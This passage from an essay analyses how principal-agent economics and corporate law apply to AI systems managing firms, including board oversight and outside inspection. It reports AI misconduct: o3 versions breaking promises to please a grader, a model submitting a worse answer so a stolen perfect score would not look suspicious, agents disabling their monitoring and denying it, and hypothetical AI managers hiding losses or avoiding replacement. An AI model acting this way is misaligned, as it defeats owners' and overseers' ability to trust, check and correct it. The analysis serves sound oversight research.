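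Real chief executives got far less than a third. Jensen and Murphy (1990), in *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives*, estimated that a chief executive's wealth changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth. That figure includes pay, options, shares and the risk of dismissal. An executive who wasted $10 million of shareholders' money therefore lost about $32,500. The formula gives such a small share only if rcv is about 307, compared with 2 in the example above. Jensen and Murphy suspected that political pressure, inside and outside companies, kept pay from depending more on results. Hall and Liebman later estimated a stronger link between pay and results.

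If executives in that period served shareholders reasonably well, much of their motivation must have come from something other than money, such as professional pride or concern for their reputation. An AI manager that ignored pay would therefore lack an incentive that was not very strong in the first place, but it might lack the others as well.

### An agent that does not want money

An AI manager presumably does not mind uncertain pay, so r is 0 and the formula sets b at 1, giving it the entire profit. This result is absurd because the formula was derived for a manager who wants money and would rather not work. If neither is true of the AI, it has no reason to choose e = b/c. It will do the same work whether b is 0 or 1, so the owners would gain nothing by giving away the profit. More "effort" from an AI system mostly means more computing, which the owners pay for themselves.

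In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best incentive pay for an agent who shares the principal's objective is zero. An AI manager that pursued the owners' aims would therefore need no bonus, and one with other aims would respond to a bonus only if money helped it achieve them. The usefulness of a bonus thus depends on the AI manager's aims, which the model's formula for incentive pay takes as given.

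Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Kolt cites the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who observed that robots maximize whatever people program them to maximize, which isn't necessarily money. He adds that bonuses and penalties address disloyalty, while AI agents often do harm through incompetence, as when a customer-service agent misstates the company's policy. Incompetence explains Luna's lost handbook, but the agents that formed cartels and lied to suppliers acted competently.

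The people who supply an AI manager do want money, so owners could pay the supplier a share of the firm's profit. Then r, c and v would describe a real business that dislikes risk. But the supplier would train its model to raise whatever figure determined the payment.

### Training on what owners can measure

Developers shape a model's behaviour partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (usually another program) scores each attempt, and the training adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Developers call the score a reward, but unlike a bonus, which works because the executive wants it, a reward changes the model whether or not the model wants anything. Developers also give most of the rewards before a company hires the model as its manager, so shareholders may never have a say in them.

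Rewards and bonuses share a serious weakness because both depend on somebody measuring performance. Holmstrom and Milgrom's article is about agents with several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Their main example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Teachers would spend more time on the tested skills and less on curiosity, writing and speech. They also cite a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers.

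Incentive pay can reduce a firm's value when owners can measure only part of a manager's work. Suppose a factory's value equals the hours its manager spends on output multiplied by the hours spent on maintenance, and the manager has ten hours. A manager on a fixed wage who is willing to follow instructions splits them evenly, and the value is 25. If the owners add a bonus for output because they cannot measure maintenance, the manager spends all ten hours on output and the value is zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove more generally that if the unmeasured task is essential and both tasks compete for the same attention, the best contract has no incentive pay, even when the manager doesn't mind risk.

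An AI manager trained on share price or quarterly profit would be in the same position as a manager whose bonus depends on it. Quarterly accounts show sales and costs fairly well, but very little about how worn the machines are, whether suppliers still trust the company, or how honest the accounts themselves are. A model that learned to raise quarterly profit could postpone repairs or book next year's sales early, as human executives already do. Jensen, Murphy and Wruck describe how managers adjust reported earnings to meet analysts' forecasts and destroy value in the process.

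Owners could add the missing items to the reward, but they could never list them all. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares designing an AI system's objective to writing a contract. Contracts between people are usually incomplete, and perhaps have to be, because nobody can specify what should happen in every case. For example, a contract for a crop of peas might not cover rotten ones.

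Holmstrom and Milgrom propose weakening the incentive. They can recommend a fixed wage because they assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will spend that effort on whatever the employer prefers. The nearest equivalent for an AI manager is a model whose developer trained it to follow instructions in general and never rewarded it for any company's profit. Shareholders would then depend on how well that general training had worked.

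Shareholders could also divide the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. In an AI-managed firm, one system could buy fuel and be trained with strong rewards for low prices, while another, trained without any financial reward, decided on repairs and investment. This should work well for fuel, but it leaves capital allocation, where shareholders have most to lose, to the system whose performance they can measure least.

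Fast-food chains use another solution, franchising, which would be hard to apply to an AI manager. Franchisees of McDonald's and Burger King kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while managers of very similar chain-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit. Franchisees can safely have strong incentives because they own the restaurant's future earnings and would lose money by neglecting it, but an AI manager has no such stake.

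### Growth as a side effect of training

Training can also spread behaviour that nobody rewarded. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained a very simple artificial agent whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. When they made a second trait more common among the good actions, it spread, although it did not affect the reward. When they made it more common among the bad actions, it declined, and when no action displayed it, it could not spread. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, closely matched these changes.

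Galbraith thought that specialists favoured growth because it brought them promotions. Hitchhiking could give an AI manager the same habit even though it has no career to advance. Suppose a manager is trained on business cases in which it either expands or waits, and is rewarded only for profit. Expanding is profitable in 60% of the cases and waiting in 40%. If the manager starts by choosing each equally often, and each round of training makes a choice more common in proportion to its success rate, expansion rises from 50% of decisions to 60% after one round and 69% after two. A capable model would probably learn to recognize the cases in which expansion is profitable. The habit would do most harm where those cases are hard to recognize, or where the firm's market has stopped growing but the training cases came from growing markets.

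Developers may be able to predict such habits. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the developers of Beam, a language model, could forecast the effects of reinforcement learning from measurements taken beforehand. They combined how common a behaviour already was with how much better it scored than the alternatives. After fitting one constant on a single training run, they predicted the gains in reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. They also used the method to predict whether particular misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different rewards, and to suppress some of them. Their examples were needless formatting and heavily templated answers, which are easy to see in the text. A preference for growth would be harder to measure, because in a growing market it looks like good management.

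### AI systems that try to please the grader

A model might also learn to work out what its grader wants and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from reward-hacking, in which a model gets a high reward in ways its designers did not intend. A model that considers cheating on a programming test, but decides against it because the grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking it. By analogy, a manager that reports a loss honestly only because it expects an audit would satisfy its owners while the audits continued, but might hide losses if they stopped.

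Reward-seeking is hard to detect from what a model does, because a model that follows its grader's preferences and one that follows its developer's intentions behave identically when the two agree. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs about what its grader and users preferred. They did this by training each copy on thousands of invented memos, news articles and style guides. One copy learned that its grader preferred one style of computer code and its users another, and the other copy learned the reverse. If each copy then wrote code in the style its grader supposedly preferred, the researchers could conclude that the model was following the grader. They first tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a grader, users or the developer's leadership, and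 it mostly identified which of these a model had been trained to please.

They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one training run without safety training. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions followed the grader more than earlier ones. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. The models' behavior in conflicts between other authorities, such as users and the law, changed little, so they were not simply becoming more responsive to everyone.

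In another test, this one of honesty, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then either keep the promise or break it to finish the job. The documents taught the model either that the grader rewarded finished work and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finished work | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
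|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The 87% was close to the late version's rate before it read any of the documents. The documents that reduced the rate to 9% did so even though they also taught the model that OpenAI's leadership preferred finished work. This is partly encouraging for owners, because a model like this is very easy to steer, but only by whoever it believes is its grader. Shareholders could control such a manager only while it believed that their opinion decided its score.

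Training a model to reward-hack seems to strengthen its tendency to follow its supposed grader's preference. In the coding-style test, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards that preference by 33 percentage points on average, while a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points. The increase was smaller for Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15.

The o3 versions are well behind current models and lacked the safety training that a commercial manager would have, but Højmark and colleagues cite signs of the same thing in newer systems. According to Anthropic, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An executive does something similar by holding back some of a good quarter's profit to make the next one look steady.

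In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect in the later version. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always produce enough reward-seeking for this test to detect. The amount and variety of training may matter.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as trying to obtain reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still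 win if training is varied enough.

Varied training favors working out what the grader rewards over learning tricks for single tasks. If 1,000 rounds of training are divided evenly among ten tasks, a trick that works for only one task is useful in 100 rounds. If they are divided among 1,000 tasks, it is useful in only one round. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in all 1,000 rounds either way. Developers can hardly avoid variety when they train an AI manager, since the job includes pricing, hiring, lending and much else.

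An AI that sincerely tried to do what the owners want would score as well as one that seeks reward, as long as the graders reward what the owners want. If graders mistakenly reward something owners would dislike in 2% of rounds, such as a persuasive but false explanation, the reward-seeker does better in those rounds and equally well in the rest. Varied training with careless graders would therefore be worse for owners than either narrow training or varied training with good graders.

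There is good evidence that developers can also train models for more than profit. OpenAI reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning aimed at good traits, such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, improved models' behaviour in a wide range of tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated this in *Beneficial Trait RL* with a small open model, gpt-oss-20b. The model improved in subjects it had not trained on, and asking it to play a bad character became less likely to make it misbehave. Their results with other models were much weaker, which they attribute mostly to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve. These findings don't rule out reward-seeking, because a model optimising for its grader's approval would also do well in tests of truthfulness.

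### Whether replacement threatens an AI manager

A human executive who loses a job also loses a salary and often a reputation. If a company replaces its AI manager, the model still exists on the supplier's computers and may be running thousands of other firms. It loses only this post, which matters to it only if it has an aim that depends on keeping the post.

An AI manager could have a reason to avoid dismissal without caring about its own survival. Suppose its training has led it to pursue company size. A successor that paid out the company's cash to shareholders would stop the expansion, so the manager has a reason to avoid being replaced. The threat of dismissal therefore affects only an AI manager whose aims differ from the owners'. Even then, the threat may not help the owners, because the manager can respond by hiding its failures instead of performing better.

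An AI manager that wanted to keep its position would lie about a bad year if, for example, an honest report brought a 40% chance of replacement and a false one only 10% because auditors seldom found the problem. Honesty would be safer if the board promised to keep any manager that reported a bad year honestly and auditors caught half of all false reports. Boards might therefore do better to threaten dismissal only for concealment and to replace an honest but mediocre manager without warning. Human executives respond to the same incentives, but boards usually cannot dismiss them as quietly or cheaply.

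An AI manager that resisted its owners would be worse than one that hid information from them. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) cites recent evidence that AI agents acquire goals such as self-preservation and will deceive people or other agents, and argues that economists' work on hidden information applies to them. Kolt warns against giving AI agents human-like interests to make penalties work. An agent that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down, so owners would make penalties more effective but weaken their ability to shut the agent down, which is one of their best protections. None of the AI managers at Andon Labs or Anthropic resisted shutdown, though they had little reason to.

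Replacing AI managers can influence how they behave even if they do not fear being replaced. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models people who keep the copies of an AI system whose behaviour they reward and discard the others. The rewarded behaviour spreads, whether or not the copies know about this or mind. Boards that kept dropping disappointing models would have a similar effect on the market, since suppliers would copy the models that boards kept.

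This kind of selection does not necessarily produce obedience. Suppose shareholders everywhere want cash in 70% of years and expansion in the other 30%, managers cannot predict which they will want, and boards discard every copy that guesses wrong. A line of copies that always pays out cash dies out the first time shareholders want expansion. Over many years, the line that multiplies fastest has 70% of its copies pay out and 30% expand each year. It survives because some of its copies always do what shareholders don't want that year.

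### How much an AI manager could keep for itself

Economists call what an agent gets beyond the minimum needed to secure its services an "agency rent". It usually arises because the principal cannot see everything the agent does. If a manager would do the job for $1 million but gets $3 million, the rent is $2 million. AI systems do not need wages, but they could take rents in other forms. Carlier and Davidson (2020) suggest computing power in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* An AI manager that needs 1,000 processors to run a company might tell the board it needs 1,100 and use the extra 100 for its own purposes.

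The economist Robin Hanson doubts that such rents would be large. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* responds to a scenario by Paul Christiano in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals, some seek influence, and people gradually lose control. Hanson points out that economists have studied agency problems extensively without finding that smarter agents are worse for their principals. Their models generally assume perfectly rational agents and still predict modest rents. He sees no obvious reason why a twelve-year-old king or queen should prefer stupid advisers. He attributes the difficulty of agency to hidden information, noisy results, agents who are hard to replace and agents who can coordinate with one another.

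Stuart Armstrong replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that this argument depends on the assumption that institutions or rivals can stop agents from abusing their position. A child monarch's advisers fear courts, soldiers and each other. Armstrong thinks we cannot count on institutions to detect and punish abuse by powerful AI systems.

Carlier and Davidson side with neither. They searched for models in which the principal understands less than the agent, asked several specialists, and found only two papers. The results of such models also depend heavily on their assumptions, so the literature gives little reason either to expect large rents or to rule them out. They think contracts would remain enforceable while AI systems were about as intelligent as people, or if other powerful AI systems helped enforce them. They also think people would soon stop using AI systems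 they could not hold to a contract. A commenter called this plausible but debatable. One reason to doubt it is that the companies Critch describes cannot stop delegating without losing business.

Hanson's argument is fairly convincing for a single AI-managed firm in a country with working courts, because its owners can hire a competing model, and banks and auditors do not depend on the manager. The difficulties he lists suggest that it would fail if the manager, the auditor and the bank's credit officer were all copies of one model. They could coordinate much more easily than three people, and competition among copies would not reduce the rent if they all behaved the same way.

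Even a modest rent could matter if an AI manager saved it. When Carlier and Davidson put Hanson's objection to Christiano, Christiano replied that his scenario did not require unusually large rents, and that AI systems could take ordinary ones and use them to gain influence later. A company that earns $1 billion a year would barely notice losing 1% of it, and might have spent more than that on human executives. If the manager took that 1% as computing, it would have $100 million worth after ten years. Carlier and Davidson note that a system that people switch off after each task could not easily accumulate anything. An AI manager that runs continuously for years would have a better chance, but owners could reduce that chance by having someone else approve the computing budget.

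### Paying an AI manager for loyalty

Owners could pay an AI manager if it had aims of its own that money could advance. The philosopher Matthew Oliver has discussed making AI programs legal persons with their own assets, from which they could pay damages. But Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, warns that a program that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. Hanson adds that AI systems that earned income could save it and might eventually control most capital.

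Giving an AI manager a share of the profit would be an expensive way to secure its loyalty. Suppose the manager could secretly divert $10 million to its own purposes, and valued that as much as having $6 million of its own. With a 5% share of the profit, it would lose only $500,000 by diverting the money. Its share would have to exceed 60% before it gained more by leaving the money in the company, and the shareholders would then have given up most of the profit they wanted to protect.

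A deposit would be cheaper. Owners could place $20 million with a trustee, who would release it to the manager after five years unless auditors discovered a diversion. This is a form of what Jensen and Meckling called bonding. If the auditors had a 50% chance of discovering a $6 million diversion, the manager's expected loss would be $10 million, and it would presumably leave the money alone. If the chance were 20%, the expected loss would be only $4 million, and it would take the money. The deposit therefore makes good auditing more effective but cannot replace it. After five years, owners would also have to give $20 million to a system that had needed the payment to stay honest.

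Owners might get better value by paying an AI manager to admit that its aims differ from theirs. They could offer it $1 million to spend on harmless purposes of its choice in exchange for evidence that it had been favouring growth. A manager that expected to be caught anyway might accept, and the owners could replace it before it did more damage. But a manager that pursued only reward might invent a confession to collect the money, so the owners would have to check the evidence. The manager would also have to trust them to pay after they had removed it.

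These payments are useful only if the AI manager does not already want to do what the owners want. An experiment like Højmark and colleagues' could test this. Researchers would teach one copy of the manager that its grader rewards growth and its shareholders want cash, and teach another copy the reverse. Each copy would then run a company with $500 million in the bank and no profitable projects left, and would see every sign that nobody would check its decisions. If the copies did what their shareholders wanted, owners would need neither bonuses nor threats. If they did what their graders wanted, the owners' instructions alone would have little effect, and whoever trained the model would have control. If both copies expanded their companies, the model would have a preference for growth that no instruction had given it. Owners would have to repeat the test for each new version of the model,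 since in o3 the tendency to follow the grader grew within a single training run.

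## Whether boards could oversee AI management

A corporation's board of directors would have to order such tests, read the results and replace an AI manager that failed. Directors would keep their legal powers over the manager, but they could use them well only if they knew what it was doing.

### What the law asks of directors

Delaware law, which governs many of the largest American companies, does not allow an AI system to be a director. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* puts a company's business under the direction of a board whose members must all be natural persons. A board needs only one member, so a company with ten thousand AI agents and a single human director would comply.

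Some companies may be able to operate without human directors. In *Self-Driving Corporations*, Armour and Eidenmüller note that a Delaware company's charter can change who manages it and, on one reading, could abolish the board. The Cayman Islands do not require any director to be human. Armour and Eidenmüller expected the first companies without human directors to be subsidiaries with one narrow function, such as running a single driverless taxi. The parent company's directors would still be accountable for setting up such a subsidiary, but nobody inside it would have a duty to watch the software.

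Directors' duty of oversight is named after Caremark, a 1996 Delaware case. A board must try in good faith to set up a system for getting information about the company, and must not knowingly ignore the warnings it receives. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), the board of the ice cream maker Blue Bell seems to have had no such system. The company had ten positive tests for listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in 2014. According to a shareholder's complaint, the managers knew about the tests but never told the board, which heard only that an outside sanitation audit "went well". An outbreak the next year killed three people. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed because, on the facts alleged, the board had no committee on food safety, did not regularly discuss it and did not require managers to report on it.

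A board that receives reports is fairly safe from claims that it failed in its oversight. *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026) describes a suit over a panel that blew out of a Boeing plane in flight because workers had not put back its bolts. The shareholders devoted ninety-five pages of their complaint to reports and presentations that the board had received over three years. In August 2026 the court treated these as evidence that the directors had been doing their job. According to *Duty of Oversight* (2026), Chancellor Allen, who decided Caremark, called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" to win with. Shareholders do sometimes recover money through these suits, and an earlier one against Boeing's board ended in 2021 with one of the largest settlements of its kind.

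This standard would be easy to meet in an AI-managed firm because an AI manager can write reports on everything at almost no cost. Directors could therefore become safer from lawsuits without understanding the company any better. Expanding too fast is also normally a matter of business judgement, not a breach of the law. A board that let an AI manager build unprofitable warehouses for ten years would probably face no liability if it had discussed the reports in good faith.

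Delaware also protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, on officers and employees, or on other people with relevant expertise. An AI system does not obviously count as a person. Directors might therefore want a human officer to sign the AI manager's reports. That would give them somebody to rely on, but it would add no scrutiny if the officer could not check the reports either.

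The law professor Pierluigi Matera argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that directors must make a sustained effort to learn what an AI model is used for, and to have it validated and periodically reviewed, because the law does not protect blind reliance. They do not have to understand how the model works inside. Directors cannot knowingly ignore a warning that never reached them, so an AI system that filtered out bad news could protect the board from liability by keeping it ignorant. Matera wants directors to look for signs that the monitoring itself has failed, such as fewer alerts, or whistleblower complaints about things the system never reported. Courts have yet to say how much of this they would require, and *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware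 court had decided an oversight claim about AI as of May 2026.

Even conscientious directors have little time to review management's decisions. Suppose eight directors each spend 250 hours a year on a company whose AI manager makes a million decisions annually. If they did nothing but review those decisions, they could give each one about seven seconds. In practice they have to rely on samples, summaries and whatever management chooses to show them.

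### Why a chief executive with AI would tell the board less

*Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) analyses how AI changes what a human chief executive brings to the board. In each of the model's two periods, the chief executive can make an effort to find a deal, and then learns whether he or she can assess it. A correctly assessed deal earns the company, say, $100 million. A chief executive who can't assess the deal can ask the board, which always knows the answer. But helping distracts directors from their other work, which costs the company $100 million with probability η. If η is 0.4, the board's help is worth $60 million on average.

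A chief executive who asks the board for help reveals that the deal was too difficult for them to assess. In the model, someone who could not assess one deal has a one-in-three chance of being able to assess the next, while an unknown newcomer has an even chance. A board that is free to fire the chief executive will therefore replace anyone who asks. If shareholders appointed a board that always did this, chief executives might stop asking, and the board would not hear about the deals on which its advice was most needed.

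Shareholders can deal with this by choosing a board that is only sometimes willing to fire. Let π be the probability that the board turns out to be tough, w the bonus for a successful deal, and B what keeping the job is worth to the chief executive. A chief executive who is stuck will ask for help only if

(1 − η)w + (1 − π)B ≥ B

The left side is the expected bonus with the board's help, plus the chance of keeping the job. The right side is the value of saying nothing, which brings no bonus but keeps the job safe. Rearranging gives the toughest board that will still hear about problems:

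π ≤ (1 − η)w/B

Now suppose the chief executive can privately consult an AI system that solves the problem with probability κ. Saying nothing becomes more attractive, because it now brings an expected bonus of κw, and the limit falls to

π ≤ (1 − η − κ)w/B

Shareholders who want to keep hearing about problems have to accept a friendlier board, and so a more entrenched chief executive. They can also pay a smaller bonus, since the job has become safer. But a smaller bonus gives the chief executive less reason to ask, so the board has to become friendlier still. If finding a deal costs the chief executive c in effort, the best arrangement for shareholders is

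w = 2c/(1 + κ) and π = 2c(1 − η − κ)/(B(1 + κ))

AI can also make the chief executive more capable. In the model this always raises profit, even though it too leads to lower pay and a friendlier board. Ferreira and Li illustrate their results with particular values, which amount to a job worth $4.8 million to the chief executive and an effort cost of $2 million if a deal is worth $100 million. Their formulas then give these results:

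| | Bonus | Chance that asking for help leads to dismissal | Expected profit over both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $4.0 million | 50% | $156.5 million |
| AI solves 20% of the problems that defeat the chief executive | $3.3 million | 28% | $156.3 million |
| The same AI also lets the chief executive handle deals 50% harder | $2.7 million | 23% | $170.0 million |

In the second row, shareholders lose about $200,000 because the option of using the AI system's answer weakens the board, even though the chief executive never uses it and still takes every difficult deal to the board. In the third row, shareholders gain over $13 million because the chief executive needs help with a third of deals instead of half. A company can therefore have worse oversight and richer shareholders. The values come from a diagram, not from data, so they do not show which effect is larger in real companies.

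The results depend on several assumptions. The board must give better advice than the AI system, or nobody would consult the board. Effort must be worth its cost, and the job must be worth at least twice that cost to the chief executive. The company must be unable to see whether the chief executive has used AI, and unable to promise compensation for dismissal. Replacing a weak chief executive must be worth more to shareholders than the job is worth to the chief executive, since otherwise shareholders would choose a board that never fired anyone, with or without AI.

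The most doubtful assumption for a large company is that shareholders choose how friendly the board is to management. Scattered shareholders mostly approve candidates the sitting board has nominated. Such a board might become friendlier than shareholders want, without gaining information that would make up for it.

Giving directors AI as well would only partly restore the chance of dismissal. If AI raised the success rate of the board's advice by the same 20 percentage points, from 60% to 80%, the chance of dismissal in the second row would rise from 28% to 42%. Returning it to 50% would require a success rate of 92%. In a summary for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, Ferreira doubts that AI will favour directors this strongly, because chief executives use it every day and most independent directors work part-time.

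AI that helped directors discover a problem for themselves would make no difference in the model, because the chief executive already reports every problem. It would help if the company could punish a chief executive for hiding one, but Ferreira and Li assume that no contract could allow this. Logs of an executive's conversations with AI systems might make such a contract more practical.

### When the manager has no job to protect

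An AI manager that does not care about keeping its post has a B of zero, which removes the conflict that drives the model. Shareholders could choose a board that would replace the manager at the first sign of weakness, and the manager would have no reason to hide such signs. If it had an aim that depended on staying in charge, B would be positive and the manager would have a reason to hide them.

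However, an AI manager would have less reason to talk to the board. A human chief executive consults directors partly because they can help, and they learn about the business as a result. In the example, once AI could solve 60% of the problems that defeated the chief executive, he or she would tell even a completely friendly board nothing, because its advice would be no better than the software's. An AI manager that was better than its directors at assessing deals would not need their advice from the start. The directors would have to order it to report, and the quality of their information would depend on how faithfully it obeyed.

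Human executives who kept their titles would still have jobs to protect. Ferreira and Li briefly consider an AI system that can find deals by itself, though they think this less realistic. At first, shareholders must raise the chief executive's bonus to make personal effort worthwhile. Once the AI system finds deals often enough, they stop paying for that effort, and the bonus and the board's toughness fall to zero. A chief executive without a bonus gains nothing by asking for help, so only a board that never fires anyone would hear about problems. An AI-managed firm could therefore end up with a poorly paid human at the top who is almost impossible to dismiss. If that person also controlled the AI manager's instructions, shareholders would have a serious problem even if the AI followed them perfectly.

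### From policing managers to choosing goals

Armour and Eidenmüller expected the old conflict between managers and shareholders to fade as software took over management, because algorithms pursue the goals people set for them. The board's hardest task would then be choosing the goal. German law, for example, requires management to act in the best interests of the company, which leaves people much discretion. Someone programming an AI manager would have to decide whether those interests meant the share price, over how many years, and how to resolve conflicts between aims.

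They also warned of "dashboard myopia", in which a company concentrates on what it can measure, such as turnover, and neglects long-term risks. They thought boards would need more technical expertise, and perhaps a committee to oversee data and algorithms. In 2013 only 3% of American public company boards had a technology committee.

Part of Armour and Eidenmüller's argument is now outdated. They wrote in 2020 that algorithms pursue set goals "precisely and thoroughly", but OpenAI's o3 models tended to do what they predicted their grader would reward. Directors would therefore still have to monitor an AI manager after choosing its goal. Armour and Eidenmüller also hoped that outside directors with general experience would be good at overseeing AI, because at the time it was mostly suited to common, recurring problems. Current systems also work on problems specific to one company, where such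 directors have less to contribute. But the paper was right that the choice of goal would matter more, since an AI manager could act on a foolish reading of a vague instruction across the whole company at once, with no middle managers to object.

The law does not always limit directors to pursuing profit. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the duty to act in a company's best interests across the common-law world, and finds that countries such as Canada and India give directors some room to consider employees. The duty also covers the decision to adopt AI. It is mandatory and broad enough to apply to new technology, but shareholders and others rarely enforce it, so they could hardly rely on it to stop a board from handing too much control to AI. Directors fear falling behind competitors, and replacing staff with cheaper software looks like what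 a duty to shareholders requires.

A broader goal might be better for employees, but it would make the objective test harder to apply. If the board told an AI manager to balance profit, jobs and growth, the manager could justify almost any use of the company's cash. A narrower rule, such as paying out all cash that the company cannot invest at an expected return of 10%, would let directors check whether the manager was following it, provided they had forecasts they could trust.

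Armour and Eidenmüller suggest that fully automated companies should have to declare a goal from a permitted range and carry liability insurance. An insurer would have reason to examine the AI manager closely because its own money would be at stake. But it would mainly look for dangers to outsiders, so it might charge a low premium even if the manager wasted retained earnings on safe but useless buildings.

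### Directors with AI systems of their own

AI could relieve directors' shortage of time. If a system read all of a company's million decisions and picked out the fifty most unusual, directors could spend hours on each of those instead of seven seconds on every decision.

According to *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026), directors so far mainly use AI to summarize papers and tidy up minutes. In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. A director at one company that makes many acquisitions asks an AI system to argue against every deal. Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards, surveyed more than 400 directors and senior executives, and 49% of the directors said their board was reviewing which decisions people should continue to make.

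Directors could use their own AI system to argue against every deal, a promising use because it would raise objections that management has not prepared for. Its value depends on how independent the system is of the AI manager. Suppose the AI manager misses a fatal flaw in 10% of bad deals. If the directors' system also misses 10%, and its mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of bad deals get past both. If both run on the same model and have the same blind spots, the figure could be close to 10%, and the directors would feel more confident for no good reason. Mark Freebairn, who recruits directors for the search firm Odgers, fears that boards will come to share the opinions of a tool that few directors understand.

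Enriques and Zetzsche warned that software chosen by managers tends to suit managers, so directors would also need to choose the system themselves. Birchall reports that one chief executive who heard about a new AI product for boards asked half-jokingly whether it could cost half as much as a director, to "make them nervous".

Some organizations have put AI on their boards. In 2014 a Hong Kong investment firm announced that it had appointed an algorithm called Vital to its board, though legally it was only an observer. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, appointed an AI board member called SKAI in 2025 and gave it a vote. The country's financial regulator objects that this breaks national law, but SKAI remains on the board as a pilot. An AI director might well understand an AI manager better than people do, but shareholders cannot sue it, and they would need someone else to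 check whether it sided with the manager.

### Monitoring that the manager cannot switch off

To oversee an AI manager, a board needs information that the manager cannot alter, as it had in the Cambridge simulation. In a real AI-managed firm, the manager might run the computers that produce the accounts, alerts and directors' papers.

OpenAI has found that AI agents sometimes interfere with the systems that monitor them. In October 2026 it disclosed that two of its agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring during ordinary coding work. One of them then denied it, as ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports. OpenAI had also seen several other agents launch software with the monitoring switched off. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company had no satisfying explanation and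 could not tell whether the agents had followed their instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring.

Whether an AI manager broke an alert system through overeagerness or to evade monitoring, the board would stop receiving alerts and could mistake their absence for good news. Clearer instructions might be enough for an overeager agent, while one that evaded monitoring would have to be kept away from the controls. A board could guard against both by having someone outside the manager's reach plant a harmless irregularity every week, such as a duplicate invoice, and check that the alert arrived.

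### Outside inspectors

Directors could also bring in people with more time and expertise than they have. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets, so it lets outsiders study the evidence and publish their conclusions. The company says evaluators should be experts who own none of its shares and do not depend on it financially. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared the arrangement to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

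Access on this scale could show a board things that management's reports would not. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also shows the limits of such access. Although METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR could at least disclose that evidence had been redacted. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides remained quite uncertain, so an inspector who sees everything may still not know what to conclude.

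SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), published a month before the access began, that METR could not be an effective check. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR, whereas a bank cannot withdraw its regulator's authority. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. An accountant would generally have to step aside from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

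The objection about authority is the strongest, but a corporation could partly answer it. If independent directors hired the inspector, and neither the chief executive nor the AI supplier could end the contract, the people being inspected would have much less power over the inspector. Redactions about how the supplier trained the model would also do less harm, because shareholders only need a believable answer to a narrower question, such as whether the model favours growth when they have asked for cash.

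Anyone inspecting a rented AI manager would need the supplier's cooperation, because the company renting it has no access to the supplier's training records. One small customer could not demand that cooperation, but thousands together might. If 5,000 firms using the same model split the cost of a $10 million inspection, each would pay $2,000. Each board would then only have to examine what its own executives had added, such as instructions and company data.

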